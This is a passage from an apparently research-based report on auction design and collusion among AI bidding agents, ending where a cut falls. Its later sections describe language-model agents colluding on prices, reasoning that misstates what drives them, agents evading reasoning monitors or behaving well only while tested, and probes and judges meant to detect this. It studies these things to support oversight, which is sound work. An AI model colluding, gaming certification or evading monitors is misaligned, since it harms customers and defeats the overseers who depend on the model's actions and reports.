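Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber proved a broader version in 1982. In their model, every bidder has some private information, and a high estimate by one makes high estimates by the others more likely. A bidder that ignores this tends to win when it has overestimated the item, a mistake known as the winner's curse. Careful bidders therefore bid less, which costs the seller money. Milgrom and Weber showed that a seller raises its average revenue by committing to publish whatever it knows, and that the open auction raises at least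 as much on average as the second-price auction, which raises at least as much as the first-price one.

Economists explain this with the linkage principle. A bidder profits from knowing something its rivals don't, and it keeps less of that profit when the price depends on what the rivals know. In a first-price auction, the winner's payment depends only on its own bid. In a second-price auction, the payment reflects one rival's estimate. In an open auction with at least three bidders, the remaining bidders see the price at which each rival drops out, so the final price reflects all the losers' estimates. A bidder with a high estimate usually has rivals with high estimates too, so it pays more when the price reflects theirs.

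The theorem covers sales of one item to bidders that start on equal terms and don't collude. The case for sealed bids comes mainly from sales where bidders collude or some are much stronger than others.

### Bidding rings

A ring is a group of bidders who agree to let one of them win cheaply. Suppose the crate is worth $90, $80 and $70 to the three makers, the supplier won't accept less than $20, and the ring picks the first maker to win.

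In an open auction, the chosen winner bids $20 and the others stay silent. If the second maker's agent cheats and bids $25, the chosen winner sees the bid and can keep raising its own until the cheat gives up at $80. The cheat gains nothing, so it has no reason to break the agreement. In a first-price sealed auction, the chosen winner bids $20 and the cheat can bid $21, win the crate and make $59. The ring finds out too late to outbid it. The chosen winner could protect itself by bidding $80, but that is $20 more than it would bid if it were competing normally.

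Sealed bids don't help against a bidding ring if the winner pays the second-highest bid. The ring's chosen winner can bid the full $90 the crate is worth to it and, because the others bid nothing, pay only the $20 minimum. A member who cheated by outbidding it would have to pay $90 for a crate worth $80 to that member. A seller worried about rings therefore needs both sealed bids and a rule that winners pay what they bid.

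A ring can still punish a cheat if the same bidders meet again. In a common scheme called bid rotation, bidders take turns to win at a low price, and compete forever if the wrong one wins. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, worked out how patient two bidders must be. Let one cheap win be worth 1, and let *d* be a bidder's patience from one auction to the next. The bidder whose turn it is to lose can win now and earn 1, or wait for its own turns and earn

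*d + d³ + d⁵ + … = d / (1 − d²)*

Waiting is better if *d* is at least 0.62. In a second-price auction the bidders need almost no patience, because the one whose turn it is can make cheating unprofitable by bidding high, at no extra cost. To rotate, the bidders only have to know who won.

### Weak bidders and timber

Open auctions can discourage weaker bidders. Suppose a large maker's value for the crate could be anything from $0 to $100, while a small maker's could be anything from $0 to $50. In an open auction, the large maker can always respond to the small one's bid, so the small maker wins only when it values the crate more. In a first-price sealed auction, the large maker doesn't see the small one's bid and risks bidding too low. The standard equilibrium for this case gives:

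| | First-price sealed | Open ascending |
|---|---|---|
| Small maker's chance of winning | 33% | 25% |
| Small maker's average profit | $4.85 | $4.17 |
| Supplier's average revenue | $22.95 | $20.83 |

If an agent has to spend $4.50 inspecting the brakes before it bids, the small maker will enter the sealed auction but not the open one. The large maker then has no competitor in the open auction and pays only the supplier's minimum price. But in the sealed auction, the crate sometimes goes to the maker that values it less.

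US timber sales show the same pattern. Athey, Levin and Seira Bejarano (2011), in *Comparing open and Sealed Bid Auctions*, studied sales by the US Forest Service, which has used both formats. Sealed auctions attracted more small bidders, sold more timber to them, and sometimes raised more money. A model in which bidders know their own values and decide whether to enter could explain both the pattern and the size of these differences. The linkage principle predicts higher revenue from open auctions, so where sealed auctions raised more, entry or some other advantage of sealing must have outweighed the linkage effect.

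### Messages hidden in spectrum bids

Bidders can also use visible bids to send messages. In 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning licences to use radio frequencies. It sold many licences at once in an open auction that continued until a round passed with no new bids. After each round, the FCC published every bid and who made it.

*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) examines all 23,157 bids in an auction of 1,479 licences that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. Two phone companies, USWest and McLeod, both wanted the licence for Rochester, Minnesota, which the FCC had numbered market 378. USWest bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where it had shown no recent interest and McLeod had held the highest bid for 35 rounds. The last three digits of the bid matched Rochester's market number. McLeod had to pay $58,000 more than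 its earlier bid to take Waterloo back. When McLeod bid for Rochester again, USWest bid $62,378 on another of McLeod's markets, and then won Rochester.

Six of the 153 bidders regularly punished rivals like this. They won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On two of the three groups of licences, they paid $2.50 for each person covered, while other bidders paid $4.34. On the third group, which the FCC had reserved for small firms, they paid about the same as other bidders before the researchers accounted for differences between markets, and less afterwards.

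It is harder to show that the signals caused the lower prices. Prices were not noticeably lower in the markets where a signal had driven off a rival. Cramton and Schwartz suggest that bidders signalled in the most contested markets, and that the threat of punishment could have held prices down elsewhere. But the six companies might also have paid less because they were better at finding bargains. The researchers inferred what the bids meant from their pattern, and acknowledge that some apparent signals may be coincidences.

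The bidders had a strong reason to divide the licences early. Cramton and Schwartz describe a simpler auction in which two bidders compete for two identical items that sell at the same price. Each would like to win both, but bidding for the second item raises the price of the first. With sealed bids, they may bid their full values, or each may settle for one item and pay nothing. In the open version, each can see how many items the other still wants. Under the model's assumptions, both immediately settle for one item and the seller gets nothing. Openness can therefore lower revenue when bidders can divide several items among themselves, although it raises revenue in Milgrom and Weber's model.

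The FCC later made bidders choose from nine fixed increments, so they could no longer write a market number into a bid. But this wouldn't have stopped all the retaliation. Of the 37 episodes that Cramton and Schwartz identified, 14 used no code, and half of those succeeded, about the same share as with codes. A bidder can punish a rival without a code as long as it knows which licences the rival is trying to win.

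Hiding bidders' identities addresses this. To guard against anticompetitive strategies, the FCC (2014) limited the information it disclosed for a 2014 auction. PolicyRisk's *FCC Auctions 200 Wireless Licenses* describes a similar proposal for Auction 113, which took place in June 2026. The FCC would withhold certain information about bidders until bidding ended and use a clock auction, in which the auctioneer raises the price of each licence until no more than one bidder wants it. The law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) notes that the FCC's standard practice is now to limit information and ban competitors from discussing their bids. Bidders in such an auction still learn that someone else wants a licence, but they are less likely to find out whom to threaten.

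### Why feedback made bidding programs compete

In Banchio and Skrzypacz's main experiment, two Q-learning programs, an early kind of AI bidder that learns by trial and error, bid against each other in up to a million auctions. The item was worth 1 to each, and they could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The programs learned only from their own results and kept no record of earlier auctions. In second-price auctions, they ended up bidding 0.95. In first-price auctions, the seller's average revenue was only 0.24, although neither program could plan to punish the other.

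The programs bid low because of how they updated their profit estimates. Suppose both bid 0.30. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. One then tries 0.35, wins every auction and earns 0.65. The other starts losing and tries different bids until it also bids 0.35, after which each earns 0.325 on average. But a program updates its estimate only for the bid it has just made, so its estimate for 0.30 still reflects what that bid used to earn. Eventually both programs try lower bids again and return to 0.30. This cycle doesn't develop in a second-price auction, because a winner pays the same whatever it bids and so gains nothing by bidding lower.

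The researchers then gave each program the lowest bid that would have won, so it could calculate what every possible bid would have earned. Against a rival that bids 0.35, a bid of 0.30 earns nothing, while 0.40 earns 0.60. The old estimate for 0.30 falls quickly, so the programs don't return to it. Their bids rose to about 0.90, close to the competitive level. Google had made a similar change in 2019, when it moved an advertising exchange from second-price to first-price auctions and began telling bidders the minimum winning bid.

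More information reduced collusion here because the programs could use it only to improve their next bid. The pricing agents in the earlier experiments could remember a rival's actions and respond to them, so similar information could help them keep prices high. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that programs with even a short memory might use feedback to learn bid rotation. Whether an agent has a memory therefore matters as much as what the auctioneer reveals.

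Later work suggests that the original collusion was unusual. Bichler and colleagues reproduced it, but it weakened or disappeared when they changed the programs' settings. The original programs began with very high estimates of what each bid would earn, which encouraged them to try every bid. When the estimates started at zero and the programs kept experimenting, they learned to bid competitively. They also bid higher when they gave less weight to future profits.

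The outcome also depended on the type of program. Exp3 gives every bid a probability and raises it for bids that have done well. Two Exp3 programs soon reached the competitive level, and a Q-learning program facing an Exp3 program reached it more slowly. Most other pairings also ended in competition, although two simple methods sometimes left prices low against certain Q-learning programs. Feedback can correct the faulty estimates that kept Q-learning bids low, but none of these programs saw the rival's bids, and many still became competitive.

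### Language models as bidders

Fish and colleagues found that their language-model agents behaved in first-price auctions much as they had when setting prices. Such agents can also remember earlier auctions, so feedback may not affect them as it affects Q-learning programs.

Other experiments have tested whether language models bid well in a single auction. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares five models with people from published experiments. It measures the average gap between actual and theoretically correct bids, as a percentage of the average correct bid. For people, the gap was 24.8% in first-price auctions and 5.6% in second-price ones, where bidders don't have to guess what rivals will do. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made larger errors in first-price auctions. But people usually bid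 too much in second-price auctions, while most of the models that made mistakes bid too little. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, made almost no mistakes.

The same second-price rule is easier to follow in a clock auction, where the price rises and each bidder decides whether to stay or leave. The gap for people was 9.3% with sealed bids, 5.8% with a clock that hid when others left, and 3.5% with a clock that showed it. So more than half of the improvement came without showing bidders anything more about their rivals.

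Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, found a similar benefit for language models with a clock that hid departures. Three agents bid for an item worth between $0 and $49 to each. On average, their bids missed the item's value by these amounts:

| Model | Second-price sealed auction | Clock auction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.50 too low | $0.10 too low |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $1.60 too low | $1.20 too low |
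| GPT-4o | $3.30 too low | $0.50 too low |
| Gemma 3 27B | $5.30 too low | $0.30 too low |

The agents learned nothing new about their rivals, so the improvement must have come from the simpler decision. An agent that values the item at $30 can see that staying in at $20 is safe, because it can still leave before the price passes $30. With a sealed bid, it has to imagine every possible set of rival bids. A written outline of the possible outcomes also helped, roughly halving the errors. Prompting agents to think about what opponents would do or believe made their play worse overall.

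Zhu and colleagues chose older models that made enough mistakes to study, and more capable models have little to gain from the clock. But the result shows that a designer can give bidders an easy decision without also showing them the other bidders, as an open auction usually does.

Bidders can also hide their intentions in an open auction by waiting. When Shah and colleagues simulated an online marketplace like eBay, agents placed 63% of the decisive bids in the last scheduled period if the closing time was fixed, but only 7% if late bids extended the auction. A fixed deadline makes an open auction partly sealed, because rivals see decisive bids too late to answer them.

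### Hiding bids during the sale and results afterwards

An auctioneer can keep bids secret during a sale and still publish the results. In Auction 113, seven bidders won 200 licences for about $3.57 billion. The FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026) published the winners' names and prices three days after bidding ended. By then, no losing bidder could use this information to retaliate in the same auction, and anyone could check who had bought what.

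Publication after the auction can still help a ring whose members expect to meet again. The FCC had last auctioned licences in these frequency bands more than 11 years earlier. For a company that discounts future profits by 10% a year, a dollar earned after that long is worth about 30 cents today, well below the 62 cents that two bidders would need to keep taking turns winning. But the same companies may meet sooner in other spectrum auctions.

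On the brake platform, the next auction may be only a week away. If its four suppliers take turns, one that has just won must wait three auctions for its next turn, so rotation requires

*d³ / (1 − d⁴) ≥ 1*

which means a patience of at least 0.82. Suppliers that meet weekly would easily meet this condition. Even yearly auctions wouldn't be rare enough if the suppliers discount future profits by only 10% a year.

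The platform can't fully hide a breach from a ring either, because a supplier that was supposed to win knows that someone cheated as soon as it loses. But the platform can hide who cheated by publishing the winning price without a name. As with an average price, the ring can then respond only with a general price war.

For routine orders, the best starting point is probably a sealed-bid auction in which the winning supplier receives the price it quoted. The platform would tell the losers the winning price but not the winner's name, which gives honest suppliers' agents what they need to improve their next quote and makes a bidding ring harder to run. If the agents still take turns winning, the platform could stop publishing the price. The rotation might continue even then, and the platform would need other remedies, such as bringing in more suppliers.

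## Letting an overseer see more than the other agents do

The brake platform's operator can record the winner's name while hiding it from the losing suppliers. It can give each supplier's agent a narrow observation function and keep a much wider one for itself, so what the agents see of one another and what the overseer sees are separate choices.

Stock markets already let regulators see more than traders do. Traders on an exchange can usually see the price and size of a waiting order but not who placed it, while regulators can find out. In 2012 the SEC ordered the stock exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that regulates brokers, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers and exchanges report to this database, which tracks each order for US shares from the broker that receives it to the final trade or cancellation, and links it to a customer. Regulators can use records like these to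 connect a spoofer with a partner that profits from its false orders, which the deceived traders can't do because they see only anonymous orders.

Regulators sometimes also reduce what rivals see. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a 2016 European case of container shipping companies signalling price rises through public announcements. The European Commission made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions, but didn't fine them.

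### How each kind of visibility affects collusion

What the suppliers see of one another determines how soon they can punish a price cut. What the operator sees determines how often it catches them keeping prices high. Let *q* be the chance that the operator fines a supplier in a period of collusion, *p* the chance that it fines an honest supplier by mistake, and *F* the fine. With *C* and *N* as the profits from colluding and competing, a colluding supplier earns *C − qF* per period on average and a competing one earns *N − pF*. Collusion stops paying, however patient the suppliers are, if

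*(q − p)F ≥ C − N*

If suppliers earn 10 by colluding and 4 by acting honestly, an operator that catches 40% of collusion and wrongly fines 10% of honest suppliers needs a fine of at least 20 to deter collusion. If its evidence is no better than guessing, it fines honest and colluding suppliers equally often (*q* equals *p*), and no fine is large enough.

This condition doesn't depend on what the suppliers can see of one another, so the operator can hide each supplier's prices from the others and still collect what it needs to catch an agreement.

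Hiding information from agents does make them less able to report collusion. For example, a supplier's agent that never learns who won can't report that the other three are taking turns winning. Idowu and colleagues propose rewarding the first colluding agent to report an agreement, and paying a bounty to agents that notice others colluding. These rewards can also backfire, because agents might file false reports about competitors, or take turns colluding and reporting to collect the money. The operator would have to check each report against its own records.

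### What an overseer can record

Overseers of AI agents can record much more than overseers of human traders, who don't write down most of their thinking. The main kinds of record are:

| Record | What an overseer can look for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, such as quotes and orders | Steady high prices, or suppliers taking turns to win | Honest agents can produce the same pattern |
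| Messages | Agreements, threats and unusual signals | Ordinary wording can have an agreed meaning |
| Tool calls and shared memory | Notes or requests that pass information to a rival | There may be far too many to read |
| Written reasoning | Plans to match or punish a rival | It may not reflect what determines the price |
| Internal activations | Numerical patterns that resemble known collusion | The overseer needs access to the model itself |

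Idowu and colleagues recommend logging actions, messages and uses of memory from the start, including when each message was sent and the route it took. Separate monitoring programs, with no stake in the trades, would search the logs for suspicious patterns. These proposals are untested, but they follow established practice. Electricity regulators, for example, screen generators' bids for prices that vary too little and for signs that several generators are withholding capacity together.

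Suppose the four brake suppliers win in strict rotation for 12 weeks. If each supplier had an equal and independent chance of winning each order, this would happen by luck about one time in 700,000. Each supplier sees only its own wins and losses, but the operator sees the whole sequence.

Even so, the pattern doesn't prove collusion. A supplier that has just won a large order may be too busy to quote a low price the next week, so honest suppliers could also end up taking turns. Agents that run on the same model may also price alike without coordinating. Unlike investigators of human cartels, overseers of AI agents can return the agents to an earlier point, block their messages and see whether the same pattern develops. Idowu and colleagues suggest tests of this kind, which require working copies of the agents.

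An overseer also has difficulty knowing what prices honest agents would have charged. In the pricing experiments, researchers could calculate the competitive price because they had set the costs and the demand. A platform operator doesn't know the costs or the demand, so it can detect a price increase more easily than it can identify the cause.

### Telling agents that someone is watching

Monitoring might also work by deterrence, if agents behave better when they know about it. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, tested this with pairs of sellers that ran on a small DeepSeek model. Some had instructions only to maximise profit, some also had a hint that cooperating with the competitor pays, and some had an order to collude. The researchers then told some agents that the government was monitoring their behaviour, their thoughts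 or both. In the results below, 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit:

| Instructions | No notice | Behaviour monitored | Thoughts monitored | Both monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit, with a hint to cooperate | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Maximise profit by colluding | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The margins of error are mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, so the fall from 0.44 to 0.28 may be noise. The clearest change was a large increase in collusion among agents with the hint to cooperate when they were told that the government was monitoring their thoughts. The reason is unclear, especially as the effect disappeared when the notice also mentioned behaviour.

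Garra's warning that someone was monitoring the market worked better, more than halving the collusion index with a larger DeepSeek model. How agents respond to a warning therefore seems to depend on the model and the wording. An operator would have to test its warning on the agents that use its platform, and again when firms change models.

The position paper also tested a language-model overseer that saw both sellers' prices and profits and could fine them. The profit index fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, well within the margin of error. The fines, at about 4% of profits, were too small to matter much because the overseer was instructed to fine the sellers as little as possible. In Garra's experiments, a penalty that grew with past overcharging almost eliminated collusion.

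An overseer also has to track prices as well as profits, because a fall in profits can look like competition even when customers are paying more. When the researchers told the sellers to avoid collusion, the profit index fell from 0.44 to 0.19, but the average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90 because the agents were pricing badly. With the same instruction, GPT-5.4 lowered its prices to the competitive level.

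### Reading the agents' reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer could read it for signs of collusion. But the reasoning may be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't reflect what drives the agent's decisions. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested whether unfaithful reasoning and collusion go together. If they did, an overseer could look for agents whose explanations didn't match their conduct.

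Nine models set prices against copies of themselves for 300 rounds. A program extracted claims about cause and effect from each agent's reasoning, such as a claim that the rival's price affects its own profit. Statistical tests then showed which of these quantities actually helped predict later ones. Lee and Park also compared the agents' stated intentions with their prices, counting a price above the rival's last one as cooperative and a price below it as competitive. Five of the models show the range of results with two sellers:

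| Model | Profit index | Match between stated and actual causes (1 is perfect) | Gap between stated and actual intent (0 is none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Faithful reasoning did not indicate competitive pricing. GPT-5 explained its behaviour most accurately but still earned well above the competitive profit. Llama-3.1 8B explained its behaviour least accurately, but it priced so low that it lost money. With three sellers, the three commercial models earned less than before, but still more than the competitive profit.

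An overseer that looked only for dishonest explanations would therefore have little reason to investigate GPT-5. But the claim in the paper's subtitle, that monitoring reasoning "cannot detect collusion", is stronger than its evidence supports. The two Claude models stated their cooperative intentions openly, so someone reading their reasoning could have noticed. Lee and Park measured whether the reasoning was faithful and didn't test a monitor that read it for collusion. Their measure of intent is also crude, because it classifies two sellers as neutral when they hold the same high price.

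*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* tested such monitors. The researchers changed the sellers' behaviour by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's activations, the values it computes while producing text. Depending on the strength and direction of this change, the profit index ranged from 0.01 to 0.78. A language model that read the sellers' reasoning estimated the chance of collusion at 32–34% throughout. None of the seven models the researchers tried as judges tracked the change, and one gave the most competitive sellers a higher average collusion score (7.6 out of 10) than the most collusive ones (3.2).

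This is stronger evidence against relying on written reasoning, although interfering with the activations may itself have caused the mismatch between the agents' reasoning and their prices. Reading the reasoning of unaltered agents helped somewhat. When the sellers had orders to collude, one judge's average score rose from 3.4 to 6.4. Remarks such as "the best strategy is to match the competitor's price" are harder to judge because they could come from a colluding agent or from one that doesn't want to lose customers.

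The position paper concludes that firms should have to certify their pricing agents based on how the agents price in tests, not on the agents' explanations. It suggests testing each agent against a variety of competitors and withdrawing the certificate if the firm later changes the agent's instructions. An agent that recognised the test could price competitively until the test ended, so certification wouldn't remove the need to watch real prices.

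### Comparing agents' internal activations

An overseer with access to the models can examine their activations. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, tried this on groups of four agents. They simulated committee votes in which some agents had agreed in private to push through a bad option. They then trained a probe on these simulations. A probe is a simple formula that uses an agent's activations to score how much the agent resembles a colluder.

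It is hard to judge a group from a single score, so the researchers tried several ways to assess the whole group. One method used the highest score, and another used the gap between the two highest and the two lowest. A third used no scores and instead measured how similar the agents' activations were. No method was best in every case, which makes sense because collusion can make one agent stand out, set a pair apart from the rest, or change how the whole group processes the same conversation.

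The probe worked very well on one new problem, a card game in which two players used covert signals to coordinate their bets. For each of the four models tested, the best method scored between 0.99 and 1.00. The score is the chance that the method ranks a random colluding game above a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Claude Sonnet, reading only the conversation, caught 11 of the 20 colluding games even after it had seen examples of collusion from the committee votes. However, the test included only 20 honest games, so a method that raised no false alarms could still have an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 14%.

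Results were weaker on other tasks, such as sabotaging a code review or promoting a worthless stock. With false alarms limited to 1% of honest runs, the best method caught 38% of the collusion with Llama-3.1-70B. By the earlier condition, a fine of about 16 would then deter suppliers with profits of 10 and 4, so a monitor that misses most collusion can still be useful if the penalties are large enough.

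The agents in all these tests had been told to collude. Rose and colleagues also tried the methods on an experiment without such instructions, in which two agents had to approve or reject each other's work but a fault kept them from seeing enough of it to judge properly. At least one agent approved work improperly in 229 of 480 rounds, and only two of those rounds contained any written reasoning about colluding. Of the five detection methods, the best scored 0.73 and three did no better than guessing. Some agents may have judged badly rather than colluded, so it isn't clear how much collusion there was to detect. But a platform operator would most need to detect unprompted coordination, and the evidence that probes can do this is weak.

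Probes may also become less reliable once agents know about them. Rose and colleagues cite later work in which Das and colleagues told colluding agents that they were being monitored. The probes still mostly gave colluding groups higher scores than honest ones, but an alarm set at a fixed score could miss many more of the colluding groups.

### The costs of a complete record

Even an accurate monitor can produce an unmanageable number of false alarms when collusion is rare. Suppose the platform handles 100,000 orders and suppliers collude on 100 of them. A monitor that catches 38% of the collusion and wrongly flags 1% of honest orders would raise 38 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Staff would have to investigate about 27 alarms to find each real case.

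One remedy is to combine evidence from many orders before raising an alarm. The monitor starts with a score of 1 for each group of suppliers and multiplies it by a new number after every order. It chooses these numbers so that they would average no more than 1 if the suppliers were honest. Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory, then guarantees that an honest group's score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If collusion doubles the score each week, the score passes 100 in the seventh week. Rose and colleagues describe this method but haven't yet tested it on agents.

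Monitoring can also make agents harder to understand. Researchers have found that agents can sometimes evade monitors that read their messages or reasoning. If an operator penalises every agent whose reasoning mentions matching a rival's price, firms may train or choose agents that charge the same prices but leave out such remarks, which would deprive the operator of evidence. The operator would do better to treat such remarks as a reason to investigate and base penalties on what the agents did.

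Keeping a full log is also dangerous, because the operator's records could contain every maker's reservation price and every supplier's costs, and one leak would expose them all. The SEC faced a similar problem with the Consolidated Audit Trail. In February 2025 it exempted brokers from reporting individual customers' names, addresses and birth years, while codes continued to link each customer's orders. The brake platform could likewise search coded records of quotes for patterns, and look at names, messages or reasoning only when it found something suspicious.

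The overseer may misuse what it sees, as the dark pool Pipeline did with its customers' orders. It may also have little reason to look for collusion. If the brake platform charges a 2% commission, it earns $20 on a $1,000 order and $19 if competition lowers the price to $950. Idowu and colleagues recommend separating oversight from operation, so that a team responsible for agents' performance can't set the thresholds for detecting collusion. They also suggest outside reviews and rotating the overseers, since human regulators can come to share the assumptions of an industry they supervise for too long.

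### Overseeing agents from several organisations

An overseer can collect different records under each of the three kinds of governance that Reid and colleagues describe. A company that runs all the agents can collect every kind of record, although it may need an outsider to check how it uses those records. On the open internet, a firm can log only its own agent's side of a conversation. Only an authority with legal power over all the firms could demand the rest, and that may be impossible if the firms are in different countries.

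The brake platform falls in between. Its operator sees what passes through the platform, but each supplier holds its own agent's reasoning. If an agent runs on a commercial model, its activations are on the AI company's computers. An AI company that served all four suppliers could compare their agents' activations, but it would hold confidential information from four competitors, much as RealPage did with landlords, and someone would have to supervise it too.

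The operator could instead require each supplier to run the probe itself and send only its agent's score. Three of the five methods that Rose and colleagues tested need only these scores, but those three did no better than guessing when agents had no instructions to collude. The two that used the full activations did somewhat better. Sharing less data would therefore weaken the monitor where the operator most needs it. A supplier could also send a false score, so the operator would need a way to check it without seeing the activations.

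## Verifying hidden information without publishing it

When the brake platform's operator hides every bid, the agents have to trust the result it announces. Suppose three makers' agents bid $90, $50 and $30 for a supplier's last crate in a sealed auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The first maker wins and should pay $50. But the operator earns a commission on the price, so it invents an $89 bid and charges the first maker $89. The winner has no reason to complain, since a rival might really have bid that much, and the losers learn only that they lost.

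*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) quotes a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging an elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower. *Cross-Chain Sealed-Bid Auctions Using Confidential Compute Blockchains* (Gebele, Mutzel and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger case, in which Google withheld the real second-highest bid in advertising auctions between 2013 and 2019 and used the difference to favour its own ad-buying tools.

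### Auctions that an auctioneer has no reason to rig

Akbarpour and Li imagine an auctioneer that speaks to each bidder privately, as if by telephone. A departure from the rules is safe if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. An auction is credible if the auctioneer can't gain from any safe departure. They compare auctions that earn the seller the most money and charge only the winner, when bidders' values are independent and come from the same distribution:

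| Format | One sealed bid each | Bidding one's true value is always best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price sealed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price sealed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

No format can have all three properties. A first-price auction is credible because the winner knows what it bid and would notice a higher charge. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer can pretend a rival is still bidding, but the real bidder may then drop out and leave the crate unsold. If the seller has set the best minimum price, this risk outweighs the possible gain.

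The result for first-price auctions depends on everyone knowing the right minimum price. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that the seller can gain by lying when that minimum depends on a cost only the seller knows. In one example, converted to dollars, two makers each value a crate at $60 or $120, and the seller's cost is $0 or $42. A seller with no costs gets a bid of $100 from the first maker, then falsely tells the second that its cost is $42 and it can't accept less than $120. The second maker agrees half the time, which raises the seller's expected revenue from $100 to $110. Makers that anticipate this will bid less. Publicly announcing the minimum price solves the problem, as does using an ascending auction.

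The winner must also be able to refuse a higher price. *Very Credible Auction* (2026) points out that a maker that bid $60 for a crate it values at $90 would still gain by accepting a later demand for $70. A platform can prevent such demands by making the original bid binding on both sides.

Changing an auction's format changes who learns which bids. In a sealed first-price auction, the auctioneer sees every losing bid, but the losers don't learn the winning one. In a descending auction, the price falls until someone accepts it, so the auctioneer never sees the losing bids, but every loser learns the winning price. Gao and Tang (2025) prove in *Private From Whom?* that this trade-off is common when the auctioneer only exchanges messages with each bidder. Beyond a certain point, hiding more from the bidders means showing more to the auctioneer. Cryptography can avoid the trade-off, but the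 bidders then have to trust it.

### Commit first, reveal later

The simplest cryptographic remedy makes agents fix their bids before anyone can read them. Suppose agent A wants to bid $80 and agent B wants to bid $60:

1. Agent A chooses a long random number and puts it into a published formula with its name and its bid. The formula produces a code, called a commitment, which A publishes. B does the same.
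2. The platform closes the bidding.
3. Both agents publish their bids and random numbers.
4. Anyone can run the formula again and check that the codes match. A wins and pays $60.

The commitment hides the bid because nobody can guess the random number. If the code were calculated from the bid alone, a rival could calculate the code for all 10,000 prices from one cent to $100 and see which one matched. The commitment is also binding, because A can't find a different bid and random number that produce the same code.

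The auctioneer can no longer invent a bid after reading the others, but it can enter several fake bids in advance and reveal only the useful ones. If it has committed to fake bids of $70 and $90, it can reveal the first, hide the second and charge A $70 instead of $60. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (Ganesh and Zhang, 2025) studies a remedy in which every commitment comes with a deposit that the bidder loses if it doesn't reveal its bid. With a deposit of $50, hiding the $90 bid leaves the auctioneer with $20 instead of the $60 it would have earned honestly. A fake bid that the auctioneer always reveals works like a higher minimum price, which on average loses more in unsold crates than it gains.

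The deposit needs to be as large as the seller's best minimum price, which is $50 if makers' values are spread evenly between $0 and $100. This rule holds when very high values are rare, but other distributions can require much larger deposits. Ganesh and Zhang also put all the commitments on a public record so the auctioneer can't show different fake bids to different agents. Without that record, the same deposit would still work for a single crate, but sales of several items would need larger deposits.

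Agents have to trust the formula and the public record, but not the auctioneer. The main drawback is that every bid eventually becomes public, including the losing ones. On a platform where the same four suppliers quote every week, this would give them price information that can help them collude. The auction also takes two rounds, ties up money, and penalises an honest agent that crashes before it reveals its bid. *On SSI-based Private Decentralized Bidding* (2026) mentions auction protocols that use timed commitments, which others can open after a long calculation if the bidder disappears.

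### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose three agents have published commitments to bids of $80, $60 and $35, then privately given the operator the bids and random numbers. The operator announces that the first agent won and owes $60. To prove this, it has to show that the winner's committed bid is at least $60, that one of the other bids is exactly $60 and that the rest are no higher.

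One method uses commitments that anyone can subtract without opening them. Subtracting $60 from the winner's commitment gives a commitment to the difference, $20, which is 10100 in binary. The operator commits to each binary digit separately, then proves that each is a 0 or a 1 and that together they make up the difference. A negative difference can't be written this way, so the winner's bid must be at least $60. To prove that a digit is valid, the operator answers random challenges that it could pass only by luck if the digit were not a 0 or a 1. A cheating operator with an even chance of passing each challenge would pass 20 in a row less than once in a million attempts.

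The winner learns that one rival bid $60 and that the other bid no more than that, but not which rival bid $60. The agent that bid $35 can work out that the other loser bid $60, but neither of its rivals learns that it bid $35. The operator still sees every bid. Commitments must close before the operator reads the bids, because otherwise it could enter a fake bid of $79 and then prove that it had followed the rules. Deposits are still necessary to deter fake bids that it enters earlier.

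A proof also covers only the numbers that someone has committed to. A supplier's agent can prove that its stock record shows more than 500 brakes, but not that the brakes are in the warehouse. Proofs are more useful when someone reliable has already signed the record, as when a bank certifies an agent's balance. *On SSI-based Private Decentralized Bidding* describes a protocol that hides the bids and the highest amount each bidder could offer, while ensuring that bidders can pay.

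*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) shows how an organiser can keep even its rules secret. The organiser commits to the rules in advance and later proves that it followed them, and the players find out if it breaks them. For example, a supplier could reject a bid and prove that the bid was below a minimum price fixed in advance, without disclosing that price.

Proofs take computing power to produce, and Gebele and colleagues consider them expensive for auctions on blockchains, even though comparing a few bids is a small calculation. Proving that a particular language model wrote a quote would be much harder, because the proof would have to cover the billions of calculations the model performs for each word.

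### Computing on inputs that nobody sees

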